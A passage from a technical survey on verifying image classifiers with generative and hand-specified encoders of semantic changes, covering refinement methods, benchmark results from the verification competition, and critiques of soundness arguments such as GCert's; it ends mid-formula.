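Most scenes are too complicated to describe in ten constants, but software can reconstruct them from photographs. A common format is the Gaussian splat, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To draw an image, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends their colours from front to back.

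*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the rendered image over a range of camera positions and angles. Most of the renderer's operations have good linear bounds, but sorting the blobs by distance does not. If several blobs could be in front, bounds on the sorted list can count the same blob more than once, which makes the upper bound on a pixel's brightness far too high. Li and colleagues compare every pair of blobs instead of sorting them, which gives the same image. In a scene with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

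The bounds are much looser in large scenes. For a simulated airport with 878,217 blobs, a 160-by-160-pixel image took 20 minutes. The camera's angle varied by only 0.11 degrees, about a quarter of the width of a taxiing cell. The average gap between a pixel's upper and lower bounds was 0.40, while sampling found a gap of 0.02. Black and white are 1.73 apart on this scale.

### What each encoder needs to know about the scene

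| Encoder | What the designer supplies | What can vary besides the position |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Images labelled with the state | Whatever varied in the images, without names |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Images labelled with the state and the conditions | The recorded conditions, such as the sun's height |
| Sun and colleagues | A map of all walls and obstacles | Nothing |
| Yang and Rinard | Dimensions and brightness of the road, camera constants | Nothing |
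| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Runway dimensions, camera constants | Nothing |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Polygons of one flat object, camera constants | A limited number of wrong pixels |
| Li and colleagues | A reconstruction of the scene, camera constants | The blobs themselves, within set limits |

Katz and colleagues chose a learned encoder because a complicated real scene often has no exact mapping from state to image. They mention lighting and skid marks, which change on a runway. The dashes, however, have a fixed length and spacing, so an exact model of the same runway could take the aircraft's position along the dash pattern as a third parameter, instead of two meaningless latent numbers. Mode collapse could not remove the dashes from such a model, but the model would show skid marks only where the designer had drawn them.

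## The cost of verifying a generator together with a classifier

The runway images in the taxiing experiments had only 128 pixels, and Katz and colleagues had distilled their generator into a small ReLU network. Generators of ordinary images are larger, and analyzing them often takes the verifier more computation than analyzing the network under test.

### Where the cost comes from

Every non-linear unit in a composed network may need a relaxation or a split. In the smallest network that Wu and colleagues verified, the digit classifier has 64 ReLUs. The generator has 200 ReLUs and 784 sigmoids, one for each pixel, which makes 94 per cent of all the units. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the generator has 4,096 ReLUs and 3,072 sigmoids, while the classifier has about 400 ReLUs. (ReLUs whose input keeps the same sign over the whole range of codes cause no trouble.)

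Because the generator has an output for every pixel, small errors in the verifier's bounds can add up. If the bounds on each pixel are 0.01 wider than necessary, and a neuron in the classifier's first layer has weights with an average size of 0.05, the bounds on that neuron's input can become 0.39 too wide over 784 pixels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, almost 16 times as many.

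The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), adds another difficulty because a verifier cannot split a smooth curve into linear cases. According to Wu and colleagues, verifiers that accepted sigmoids at the time relaxed each one only once and could not continue if the proof failed. A designer can avoid the problem by ending the generator with ReLUs, as GCert does, but must train it that way.

The number of pieces in input splitting can also grow exponentially with the number of latent dimensions. Verifying only a line segment in the latent space avoids this growth and requires computation polynomial in the width of the layers, but it covers only one direction of change.

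### Refining a sigmoid only where a proof fails

Wu and colleagues start with coarse bounds on the sigmoids and tighten them only when a proof fails. This is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a well-known verification technique.

Their method first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. It then runs the verifier Marabou, which handles the ReLUs exactly. If Marabou proves the property, the method stops. If Marabou returns a counterexample, the method recomputes every sigmoid in it. If all the values are correct, the counterexample is real. Otherwise it is spurious, and the method adds a tighter bound to some of the sigmoids with wrong values and runs Marabou again.

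For example, let z be the input to one pixel's sigmoid and let it range from 0 to 4. Suppose the rest of the composed network makes the correct class's lead equal to

σ(z) + 0.2|z − 2| − 0.8.

The lead is lowest at z = 2, where it is 0.081, so the property holds.

Over this range, the sigmoid lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.982), so the coarse lower bound on the pixel is that line, 0.5 + 0.1205z. Marabou finds a counterexample at z = 2 with a pixel value of 0.741, which gives a lead of −0.059. But the true pixel value there is σ(2) = 0.881, so the counterexample is spurious.

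The refinement adds a lower bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve at z = 2:

- 0.5 + 0.190z for z up to 2
- 0.881 + 0.051(z − 2) for z above 2

At z = 2, the pixel must now be at least 0.881, which rules out the counterexample. The lowest lead in the next run is 0.081, so Marabou proves the property. The new lower bound is also closer to the curve elsewhere, and the largest gap between them falls from 0.14 to 0.04.

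Below z = 0 the sigmoid curves upward, so the lower bound there uses tangents. If z can be positive or negative, one of the two slopes may have to be a conservative estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that two linear pieces are enough to exclude a given spurious counterexample without excluding any point of the curve. However, straight pieces never match the curve exactly, so if a property holds by a tiny margin, the verifier may keep finding new spurious counterexamples until time runs out.

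Each new bound also gives Marabou another pair of cases to check, here z below 2 and z above 2. The method therefore refines at most 30 sigmoids in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

### What refinement adds

To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues searched for the largest radius δ in the latent space at which they could prove the classifier's answer stays correct. They took the first 100 correctly classified images, raised δ in steps of 0.02, and allowed 20 minutes per step. The semantic change was shear for digits and fog for CIFAR-10.

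The table compares three configurations. The first uses linear bounds alone, the second runs Marabou with exact ReLUs but keeps the coarse bounds on the sigmoids, and the third adds refinement. For each, the table lists the mean radius and the average time in seconds at the largest radius proved. For digits, network size is the number of hidden ReLUs.

| Generator and classifier | Linear bounds | Marabou | Marabou with refinement | Time, Marabou | Time, with refinement |
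|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 200 and 64 | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 7.8 | 84.1 |
| Digits, 400 and 64 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.118 | 20.4 | 114.8 |
| Digits, 200 and 192 | 0.099 | 0.135 | 0.146 | 41.3 | 186.9 |
| Digits, 400 and 192 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 75.7 | 163.3 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller output filters | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 33.5 | 140.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger output filters | 0.131 | 0.180 | 0.194 | 13.7 | 112.5 |

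In the first row, refinement raises the mean radius by 0.018, slightly less than one step of the search. Because the code has eight numbers, a set with a radius of 0.157 has 2.6 times the volume of one with a radius of 0.139, so the gain is larger than it seems. The average time rises about elevenfold, partly because the sets are larger.

Doubling the generator's hidden layer lowers the refined radius from 0.157 to 0.118, while tripling the classifier's ReLUs lowers it only to 0.146. This suggests that the generator is the main obstacle, but the comparison is not exact because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a radius of 0.1 can correspond to different amounts of shear in different generators.

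Refining every sigmoid from the start worked less well. With either two-piece or three-piece bounds on all 784 sigmoids, the mean radius in the first row was 0.137, slightly below the result without refinement. The extra cases slowed Marabou down more than the tighter bounds helped.

Refinement also helps with ordinary pixel noise. Wu and colleagues combined it with PRIMA, a relaxation that treats groups of neurons jointly, and tested it on classifiers that use sigmoids throughout. On a nine-layer network, the number of images verified rose from 57 to 96 out of 99, while the average time rose from 136 to 324 seconds.

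### How the proofs fall away with radius

Wu and colleagues also tested ten kinds of change at fixed radii, using the larger digit networks from the table above. For each change, they again took the first 100 correctly classified images and allowed 20 minutes per query. The table gives the number of images they certified.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
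| Digits, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The results for digits fall most steeply for scale, shear and rotation, which move the strokes across the pixel grid. Developers could use such results to find where a classifier needs more training, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But the rows are hard to compare because each change has its own generator. The rotation generator was trained on digits rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction, so a radius of 0.1 may correspond to a much larger visible change than the same radius in the brightness generator.

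An image may be uncertified because the verifier found a counterexample or because it ran out of time, and both probably happened. For shear at δ = 0.5, the verifier certified no images but took 136 seconds on average, so some queries presumably ended early with a counterexample.

### Comparing training methods

Wu and colleagues used the same method to compare training methods on sheared digits. They tested ordinary training, training on generated images, adversarial training against pixel noise, and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for patterns that hold across several data sets. The certified figures are percentages of 500 correctly classified images, and each proof rules out only one wrong class.

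| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, generated | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial, pixel noise | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| Generated images | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

Training on generated images gives the best results. The middle two rows differ by less than a point in both accuracy on generated images and certified share at δ = 0.05, but at δ = 0.1 adversarial training has twice the certified share of the other row. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on generated images is a poor substitute for verification. Some of the gap at δ = 0.1 may come from the verifier, because a certified share is only a lower limit on the share of images for which the property holds.

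### Leaving the generator out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio verify latent sets without passing them through a generator. They split the network under test into two parts. The early layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the later layers, called the task head, turn the features into an answer. They attach a second branch, the encoding head, to the early layers. It turns the features into a latent code of the same length, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the image from this code.

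The encoding head is invertible, so each code corresponds to exactly one list of features. The verifier starts with a set of codes, applies the inverse of the encoding head to get features, and passes the features through the task head. It does not need to analyse the early layers or the decoder. The decoder is needed only for training and for turning counterexamples into pictures.

Suppose the encoding head maps two features, h₁ and h₂, to the code (2h₁ + h₂, h₁ + h₂). Its inverse maps a code (z₁, z₂) to the features (z₁ − z₂, 2z₂ − z₁). If a photograph has features (1, 0) and its mirror image has (0, 1), their codes are (2, 1) and (1, 1). The inverse maps the midpoint of these codes, (1.5, 1), to the features (0.5, 0.5).

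This midpoint is the average of the two lists of features. When the encoding head consists only of weighted sums, a straight segment of codes always corresponds to a straight segment of features, so the code adds nothing to such a query. An invertible activation function in the head would make the path through the features curved, and the code would then matter. The code also matters when a query varies a single latent number that training has tied to an attribute, such as the angle of an object.

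Hanspal and Lomuscio compared the two approaches on a classifier that predicts a person's gender from 64×64-pixel CelebA photographs. They used 100 queries to test whether the prediction stays the same on the path between a photograph and its mirror image. The first three rows show results with a separate decoder in front of the classifier, and the last three show results with an encoding head. Times are averages over the queries proved.

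| What the verifier analyses | Activations | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Inverse head, 32 latent numbers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Inverse head, 192 latent numbers | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 |
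| Inverse head, 392 latent numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The encoding head clearly reduced verification time. With photographs of 128 by 128 pixels and a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs, it again yielded at least 95 proofs out of 100, averaging under two seconds each, while the largest decoder again yielded none. The method also yielded 92 to 96 proofs per 100 queries on ResNet18 classifiers of traffic signs and household objects.

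With the small decoder, the verifier settled every query, and 39 of its answers were counterexamples. The number of proofs therefore differed because the encoding head changed the set of inputs in the query, not because it helped the verifier finish. The decoder's blurry images may have caused mistakes that real photographs would not, or the path through the features may have missed real changes that cause mistakes.

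Even with the encoding head, verification is still difficult when many latent numbers vary at once. When all 32 could change independently, the largest radius at which Hanspal and Lomuscio could prove anything was 0.01, and they succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of the queries. They did much better when they varied one number at a time, and for many images they proved robustness over almost the whole range of a number that training had tied to an attribute.

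### Turning counterexamples back into pictures

Each counterexample the verifier finds is a latent code. The decoder turns this code into an image, but the network under test may classify that image correctly, because the decoder does not exactly reverse the latent encoder. Hanspal and Lomuscio call a counterexample valid only if the network also misclassifies the decoded image.

On CelebA, only 34 per cent of the counterexamples were valid, compared with 85 per cent for traffic signs and 70 per cent for pictures of clothing. But even an invalid counterexample is a good place to start looking for a real failure. A short gradient search around each invalid code raised the share of valid counterexamples to 100 per cent on CelebA, 92 per cent for traffic signs and 96 per cent for clothing. On CelebA the search took a median of about 3 steps, compared with 174 for a gradient search that started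 without the verifier's code.

### A network that helps define its own test

The encoding head receives its features from the network under test, so the network helps to define the set of inputs on which the verifier tests it. Hanspal and Lomuscio raise this objection and reply that the early layers and the encoding head together can count as an independent latent encoder. On this view, the method has the same structure as the usual one, but the inverse of the head does the job of a decoder followed by the early layers, with less computation.

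They also see an advantage in using the network's own features. A separate latent encoder may give the same code to a face with glasses and a face without them, in which case the decoder cannot reproduce the difference and the proof does not cover glasses. If the network's own early layers produce the same features for both faces, the network must give both the same answer.

This argument works when two images have identical features, but it does not show that the features of a half-turned head lie on the path between the features of the two end images. If the early layers handle half-turned heads badly, the features of those heads may be far from that path, and the proof will miss the failure. A separate decoder can also miss real images, but its errors do not necessarily occur on the same images as those of the network under test.

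Hanspal and Lomuscio say that developers may also have to retrain the original network together with the new parts, because its late layers may have discarded too much information for a decoder to reconstruct the image. The proof would then apply to the retrained network, not the original one.

### What current verifiers can handle

Benchmarks in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers now include generators. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the organisers scored every benchmark that year and that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all of them. These included one on distribution shift, which CORA also entered, and two with adversarially trained generators, both of which nnenum also entered.

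α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, can now also split on non-linear functions other than ReLU. Verifiers that can do this no longer have to stop when their first relaxation of a sigmoid is too loose.

The 2026 competition scored all three generator benchmarks in its main track. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and finishing faster within the time limit earned no extra points. The benchmarks cover the sheared digits of Wu and colleagues (distribution shift), generated road scenes, and the distilled runway generator with its taxiing controller. The taxiing benchmark tests whether a simple linear formula matches the controller's output to within a set margin. The table shows how many problems each tool solved, according to Ladner and colleagues. A dash means they list no result.

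| Tool | Distribution shift (72) | Road scenes (21) | Taxiing (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 72 | 20 | 60 |
| Vibecheck | 72 | 20 | 60 |
| PyRAT | 72 | 19 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 72 | 16 | 60 |
| CORA | 72 | 7 | 60 |
| n2v | 72 | 6 | 54 |
| NNV | 57 | 11 | 60 |
| SuperSimple | 61 | – | 15 |
| nnenum | – | 1 | 60 |
| Bright | – | – | 60 |

The table leaves out ACT, which gave 65 correct and 7 wrong answers on distribution shift, and Agate, which solved none of these problems. It also leaves out SobolBox, whose positive verdicts come from sampling. (Vibecheck's developers used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to write it in two months.)

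The distribution-shift benchmark has become easy for most tools. On the benchmark's last four proofs, PyRAT took between 0.14 and 0.64 seconds, α,β-CROWN about 0.4, CORA 0.4 to 2, and Vibecheck under 2. NeuralSAT took nearly 12 seconds, NNV about 30, and n2v between 49 and 131. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, found 53 of the 64 proofs. Because a benchmark's difficulty depends on the ranges its designers choose, these results don't mean that α,β-CROWN would prove rotation at δ = 0.5 just as quickly.

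The taxiing benchmark is easy for similar reasons. Its generator is a small ReLU network, only four inputs vary, and each query covers a small part of their range. PyRAT took at most 1.6 seconds per problem and Vibecheck about 2 seconds, while nnenum took up to 146 seconds.

The tools' results differ much more on the road-scene benchmark. It also has only five inputs, but its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers, which many verifiers support poorly. The time limit averaged 17 minutes per problem. The two leading tools each solved all but one problem, finding 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

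### Compared with a formula

A hand-specified formula usually gives the verifier an easier problem than a learned generator does. With their single-layer blur encoder, Brückner and Lomuscio could verify a classifier with 11.7 million parameters. Wu and colleagues used a learned generator, and the largest digit classifier on which they tested blur has 192 hidden ReLUs.

The difference is just as large for rotation. Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees in 0.4 seconds per image. With the learned rotation encoder, Wu and colleagues certified 51 of 100 at the smallest radius they tested, in an average of 39 seconds. The classifiers and image sets differ, so the comparison is rough. But an angle is a single number, so a range of 30 degrees can be cut into 30 one-degree pieces. Cutting each of eight latent numbers into 30 would give more than 600 billion pieces,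 too many to manage even if work were shared between them, as in implicit splitting.

A hand-specified encoder makes the verification problem easier, but a designer has to derive the formula, choose details such as interpolation and padding, and check the result. A learned encoder needs examples instead, and Wu and colleagues think the expense of collecting them may be justified when safety is at stake. In their experiments, a program produced every changed image, so for brightness, contrast, blur, rotation, scale and shear, a designer could have used a hand-specified encoder and avoided the extra work of verifying a generator.

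A formula can also take a lot of computation to verify, as with the time-warping encoder in VeriS and the rotation layer in Semantify-NN. The designer of a learned encoder can choose the generator's size and how many latent variables it has, within the limits of what a small network can learn. A small generator trained on the output of a complicated formula may therefore be easier to verify than the formula itself, but the proof then covers the generator's images, not the formula's.

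## How closely each kind of encoder matches the real changes

A proof about the composed network f(g(p)) covers only the images that the encoder g produces over the permitted range of parameters. The proof's usefulness in practice therefore depends on how closely those images match the ones that real changes produce.

### Missed and surplus inputs

An encoded set can both leave out real changed images (missed inputs) and contain images that never occur (surplus inputs). If a camera can turn by 0 to 30 degrees and the encoder produces turns of 5 to 40 degrees, the encoder misses the turns below 5 degrees and adds those above 30.

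If an encoder misses real inputs, the verifier may prove the network robust even though it fails on one of them, such as a turn of 3 degrees. When a proof fails, the counterexample may be a surplus input, such as a turn of 38 degrees. Surplus inputs cannot make a successful proof wrong, because a network that is correct on the whole encoded set is also correct on the real images in it.

A generator that cannot produce an attribute makes the network look more robust than it is. Suppose a face-recognition network fails on people who wear glasses, and one latent number is supposed to add glasses. If changing that number has no effect on the generated face, the composed network's output is constant, and the verifier easily proves robustness over the whole range. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that a failure in either the latent encoder or the generator may make the network's output wrongly appear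 independent of the attribute.

Yuan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an attacker uses photographs with open eyes but the generator was trained only on closed ones. They consider this outside the scope of any certification tool, because such tools give no guarantees about changes they have not verified, and they suggest fine-tuning the generator on photographs with open eyes. That answer assumes the user knows what the generator can produce. The user can find out whether the eyes ever open by generating the images at both ends of the certified range for the latent number labelled "eyes", since the range alone does not show this.

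### Formulas and cameras

A hand-specified encoder represents either exactly the images its formula produces or a larger set that contains them, but the formula may not describe the real changes accurately.

For example, the haze formula described earlier mixes every pixel with the fog colour in the same proportion z, but in real fog, light fades with distance. If fog removes 1 per cent of the light per metre, z should be 0.18 for a sign 20 metres away and 0.63 for the trees 100 metres away behind it. Suppose the sign and the trees both have a pixel value of 0.2 in clear air, and the fog's value is 0.8. In the fog, the sign becomes 0.31 and the trees 0.58. The haze encoder gives both the same value at every z, so the foggy photograph is a missed input. A better formula would need the distance to the object in each pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record.

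Adding one parameter sometimes lets an encoder represent a real change that it would otherwise miss. Cameras usually store brightness on a curved scale, so doubling the exposure does not add the same amount to every pixel. On the standard sRGB scale, a value of 0.2 rises to about 0.29 and a value of 0.6 to about 0.82. An encoder that only adds a constant b cannot represent this change. The brightness and contrast encoder, (1 + c)x + b, can represent it with c = 0.335 and b = 0.018, except for the very darkest pixels and any further processing inside the camera.

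The grid searches for the colour and rotation encoders cannot reveal such mismatches, because they generate their test images with the same formulas. Wong and Kolter provide some evidence of mismatch for the simplest hand-specified set, a ball of pixel noise. They tested two published CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist pixel noise on images with fog, snow, blur and similar corruptions. Accuracy fell from 90.8 to 74.4 per cent for one and from 89.7 to 71.2 per cent for the other. The accuracy of a classifier trained adversarially on their learned set fell less, from 94.6 to 90.3 per cent.

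The comparison favours the learned set, as the researchers acknowledge, because the other two classifiers were not trained on corrupted images. The corruptions also come from a program, so the experiment measures how badly one formula covers the results of other formulas, but not how well any formula matches the changes in real camera images.

A direct test would be to photograph the same scenes with and without the change, then search the encoder's parameters for the image closest to each changed photo and measure the remaining difference. For encoders with one or two parameters, searching a fine grid is enough. Wong and Kolter use essentially this test for learned encoders.

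### Approximation errors of learned encoders

For each test pair, Wong and Kolter start from the latent encoder's code for the changed image and take 50 gradient steps within the permitted ball to find a code that reproduces the image better. The approximation error is the remaining squared difference, averaged over all pixels and then over all test pairs. It measures how far the set is from containing the changed images. The average error for random codes and the largest error that a gradient search can find in the ball are measured on the same scale.

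| Setting | Closest image | Random image | Farthest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated, scaled and moved | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Indoor lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

In all three settings, the closest image is about five to eight times better than a random one. The search therefore finds codes that fit the particular change, and the generator has learned more than an average.

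The errors should not be compared across rows, because the digit error, which is much larger than the others, was probably measured on a wider pixel scale. The farthest image in the digit set has an average squared difference of 1.03, and the maximum would be 1 if all pixel values lay between 0 and 1.

If CIFAR-10 pixel values range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per value. The same error could come from an image that is perfect except for five white pixels that should be black. For the lighting photographs, which measure 125 by 187 pixels, an error of 0.006 could come from a completely wrong patch of 12 by 12 pixels, large enough to hide a small object.

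The average over test pairs can also hide failures. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 12 corruptions in equal numbers, so a generator with an error of 0.06 on snow and none on the other eleven would also average 0.005.

The gradient search can miss the best code, so the true errors may be lower. On digits, it reduced the error from 0.29 to 0.11. On CIFAR-10, it ended slightly worse than it began, at 0.006 instead of 0.005. (The recall test on the taxiing generator avoided this uncertainty by using a verifier to search the whole latent range.)

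Indoor lighting is the only one of the three settings in which Wong and Kolter compared the learned set with photographs of a real change. The 30 test scenes did not appear in training, so the low error is good evidence that the set also fits lighting changes in similar rooms with similar lamps. The error rose to 0.008 when they doubled the width and height of the photographs, and to 0.009 when they doubled them again.

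Surplus inputs are harder to measure. Wong and Kolter point out that even a perfect set would have a high error for its farthest image, because a digit turned 45 degrees to the left differs greatly from the same digit turned 45 degrees to the right. A high error therefore does not show that the set contains surplus inputs. A proper measure would be the distance from a generated image to the closest real one. For the digits, a program could find the closest real image by searching over angle, size and position, but for the indoor scenes it would have only 25 photographs of each scene to search.

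### Why latent radii cannot be compared

How large a change a certified latent radius covers depends on the generator. Suppose two generators each rotate a digit by an angle proportional to a single latent number. One is trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction, the other on rotations of up to 10. If all angles are equally common in training, one standard deviation of the latent prior corresponds to about 35 degrees in the first generator and 6 in the second. A radius of 0.1 standard deviations then covers 3.5 degrees in the first and 0.6 in the second. A classifier that tolerates rotations of up to 2 degrees, but no more, is therefore robust at this radius under the second generator but not under the first.

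Even with one generator, the same radius can represent different amounts of change for two images, because the prior network rescales it for each. Wu and colleagues measured a mean certified radius of 0.253 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with one fog generator and 0.172 for the same classifier with another. In Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment, the radius needed to cover the same lighting conditions was 17, 25 or 21, depending on the resolution of the photographs.

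Developers can convert the radius into a measurable quantity, such as the share of real changed images whose codes lie within it or the average difference in pixel values. When the change has a physical unit, such as degrees, measuring that change in the generated images gives the most useful figure.

### GCert's soundness argument

Yuan and colleagues argue that GCert's line segments have neither missed nor surplus inputs. The argument rests on a continuity condition, which requires that for any two codes z and z′

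d(z, z′)/C ≤ d(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·d(z, z′),

where d is the distance between two codes or two images and C is a constant. If a segment missed a changed image, they reason, two different codes would have to produce the same image, which the left-hand inequality forbids.

A generator can satisfy the condition on pairs of codes and still miss real images, because an image it cannot produce has no code and so cannot violate the condition. For example, suppose the real change moves a two-pixel image along the curve (t, t(1 − t)) as t goes from 0 to 1, and the generator produces (z, 0) as z goes from 0 to 1. Both paths start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 0). The generator satisfies the condition with C = 1, the best possible value, but produces none of the real images between the two ends.

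The argument that the segment contains no surplus inputs fails on the same example. Yuan and colleagues reason that an image that does not belong on the segment would cause a sudden jump, which the right-hand inequality forbids. But the generator reaches the image (0.5, 0), which does not belong, without a jump. The inequality limits only how fast the image changes, so a face that gradually changes gender while it turns also satisfies it. GCert chooses perpendicular latent directions to prevent such mixing, but perpendicular directions can still change related features of the image.

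The condition also conflicts with another part of the method. GCert's search for directions relies on some latent directions having almost no effect on the image. Moving along one of these changes the code a lot but barely changes the image, so C has to be very large. If a direction had no effect, no value of C would work.

Training does not guarantee the condition, because it only lowers a penalty on randomly chosen codes. Yuan and colleagues estimated C from 10,000 inputs for each data set and got values from 2 to 5, but the largest value in a sample is only a lower limit on the true constant. Even if C is 5, one step along a segment can change the image 25 times as much as another step of the same length, so certifying 90 per cent of a segment does not necessarily certify 90 per cent of the turn or the smile.

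They also tested the generated digit images directly. For each geometric change, they took 100 pairs of end images, generated 100 images between each pair, and measured the smallest rectangle around the digit. With end images 30 degrees apart, for example, no generated digit was more than 30 degrees from either end. For each change, all 10,000 images passed. This is reasonable evidence that the generator rarely overshoots. But a generator that produced only the two end images would also pass, so the test cannot detect missed inputs.

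### Does the continuity penalty favour blending?

GCert's continuity penalty is zero for a cross-fade between the two end images. For example, if a white dot moves across a row of three black pixels, from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), the cross-fade halfway along is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two grey dots. The correct image, (0, 1, 0), has a penalty of 1.22, its distance from the cross-fade. The penalty therefore pushes the generator towards the double exposures that made convex hulls a poor description of rotation.

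A second rectangle test gives some evidence that the original training objective counteracts this push. Yuan and colleagues checked that moving a digit leaves its size and angle unchanged. A strong cross-fade would probably fail this test because the rectangle would have to enclose both copies of the digit. The test could miss a faint second copy, depending on how bright a pixel must be to count as part of the digit. The researchers did not test weather, style or facial changes this way because the correct intermediate images are unknown.

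### A narrower set than DeepG's

In tests on 100 digits, GCert produced tighter sets for geometric changes than DeepG. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the average gap between a pixel's upper and lower bounds was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert. For shifts of up to four pixels, it was 0.144 with DeepG and 0.087 with GCert. GCert's gaps are therefore about 40 per cent narrower, which is the figure Yuan and colleagues give with their results. They also describe GCert's sets as around 60 per cent tighter than the best earlier results, which is close to how much wider DeepG's gaps are than GCert's (60 to 66 per cent).

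Narrower bounds are better only if they still contain every real change. DeepG's bounds provably contain every image that the rotation formula produces, while GCert's contain every image that its generator produces. The experiment compares the widths of the bounds but does not test whether GCert's bounds contain the rotated digits.

For a single pixel, the smallest range that includes every real value runs from its darkest to its brightest value over the rotation. In the earlier example with the striped image, DeepG's upper limit was at most 1.046, and the pixel reaches 1. Lowering that limit by 40 per cent would exclude real rotations. DeepG's limits may have been looser on the 100 digits, so the published figures do not prove that GCert misses any real changes.

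A simple test would be to use the rotation formula to turn each digit to a thousand angles and check whether every pixel stays within GCert's bounds. Small violations might only come from a different interpolation rule, but large ones would identify rotated digits that the bounds miss.

### Measuring distance and disentanglement in the latent space

Hanspal and Lomuscio check the codes instead of the images. Their method verifies segments between the codes of two images and assumes that the images in between have codes near the segment. To test this, they apply a transformation to an image at several strengths, join the codes of the two most extreme versions with a segment, and measure how far the codes of the other versions lie from it. They divide this distance by the square root of the number of latent dimensions to compare latent spaces of different sizes.

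For example, if the extreme versions have codes (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a half-turned version has code (2, 1), the distance from that code to the segment between the extremes is 1. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71.

Most distances for traffic signs, clothing and 3D objects were low compared with those in an untrained latent space. They fell further when training encouraged the latent encoder and decoder to reverse each other, or when a second network, trained to recognise realistic images, guided the path. But the verification results hardly changed.

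Even when the distance is low, the real image is not on the segment. A verifier could widen the segment to include it, but then every latent number would have to vary. A scaled distance of 0.3 means each number is typically off by 0.3, far more than the 0.01 at which the proofs stopped when all 32 numbers varied.

Their second measure is for queries that vary a single latent number tied to an attribute. It tests disentanglement, meaning that each attribute affects only its own number. For an attribute that is either present or absent, they divide the largest value among the other numbers by the value of the attribute's own number. If a photograph with glasses scores 0.9 on the number for glasses and the largest other score is 0.3, on the number for beards, the ratio is 0.33. For a continuous change such as rotation, they compare how much the numbers vary over a batch of images. Training with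 labelled attributes gave low ratios, while ordinary training gave ratios near 1, meaning that a wrong number responded about as strongly as the right one.

The ratio tests only the direction from image to code. A low value does not guarantee that raising the number for glasses adds glasses to the decoded image. To test the other direction, Hanspal and Lomuscio trained a separate detector and counted how often it found the intended change in decoded images. The detector found the change less often with larger latent spaces, where it was harder to train for both good reconstructions and distinct attributes.

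### What a counterexample can reveal

When a proof fails, a person must inspect the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the image shows a smear that no weather would cause, the generator needs improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that such failures reveal regions where the generator had too little training, so developers know what data to add.

They also want people to check which changes the generator has captured. They compare this to industrial practice, where verification teams work with product teams and keep adjusting the specification.

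This diagnosis finds only surplus inputs. A missed input has no code, so it cannot appear as a counterexample, and a successful proof produces no image to examine. Repairs can create missed inputs, which is why Katz and colleagues measured recall again after narrowing the taxiing generator's latent range. Checking for missed inputs requires real changed images that were not used in training.

### Including the encoder's error in the guarantee

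*GSmooth* (2022) takes account of the mismatch between a learned encoder and the change it imitates. The method handles changes that a program can produce but that are hard to analyse, such as zoom blur and pixelation. A surrogate network learns to imitate the program from an image x and a parameter θ, such as the strength of the blur. It has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁, F₂ and H are smaller networks. Because θ is the program's own parameter, the certified radius has the same meaning for every surrogate, unlike a radius in learned latent units.

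The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing over random values of θ. Smoothing is easiest when applying a change twice gives another change of the same kind, as it does with shifts. Zoom blur lacks this property, so the method also adds noise inside the surrogate, which makes the combined change well-behaved enough for the mathematics to work. As with other smoothing methods, the guarantee is probabilistic.

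If the surrogate's output is always within ε of the program's, a certified radius R for the surrogate gives a radius of at least

R(1 − Aε)
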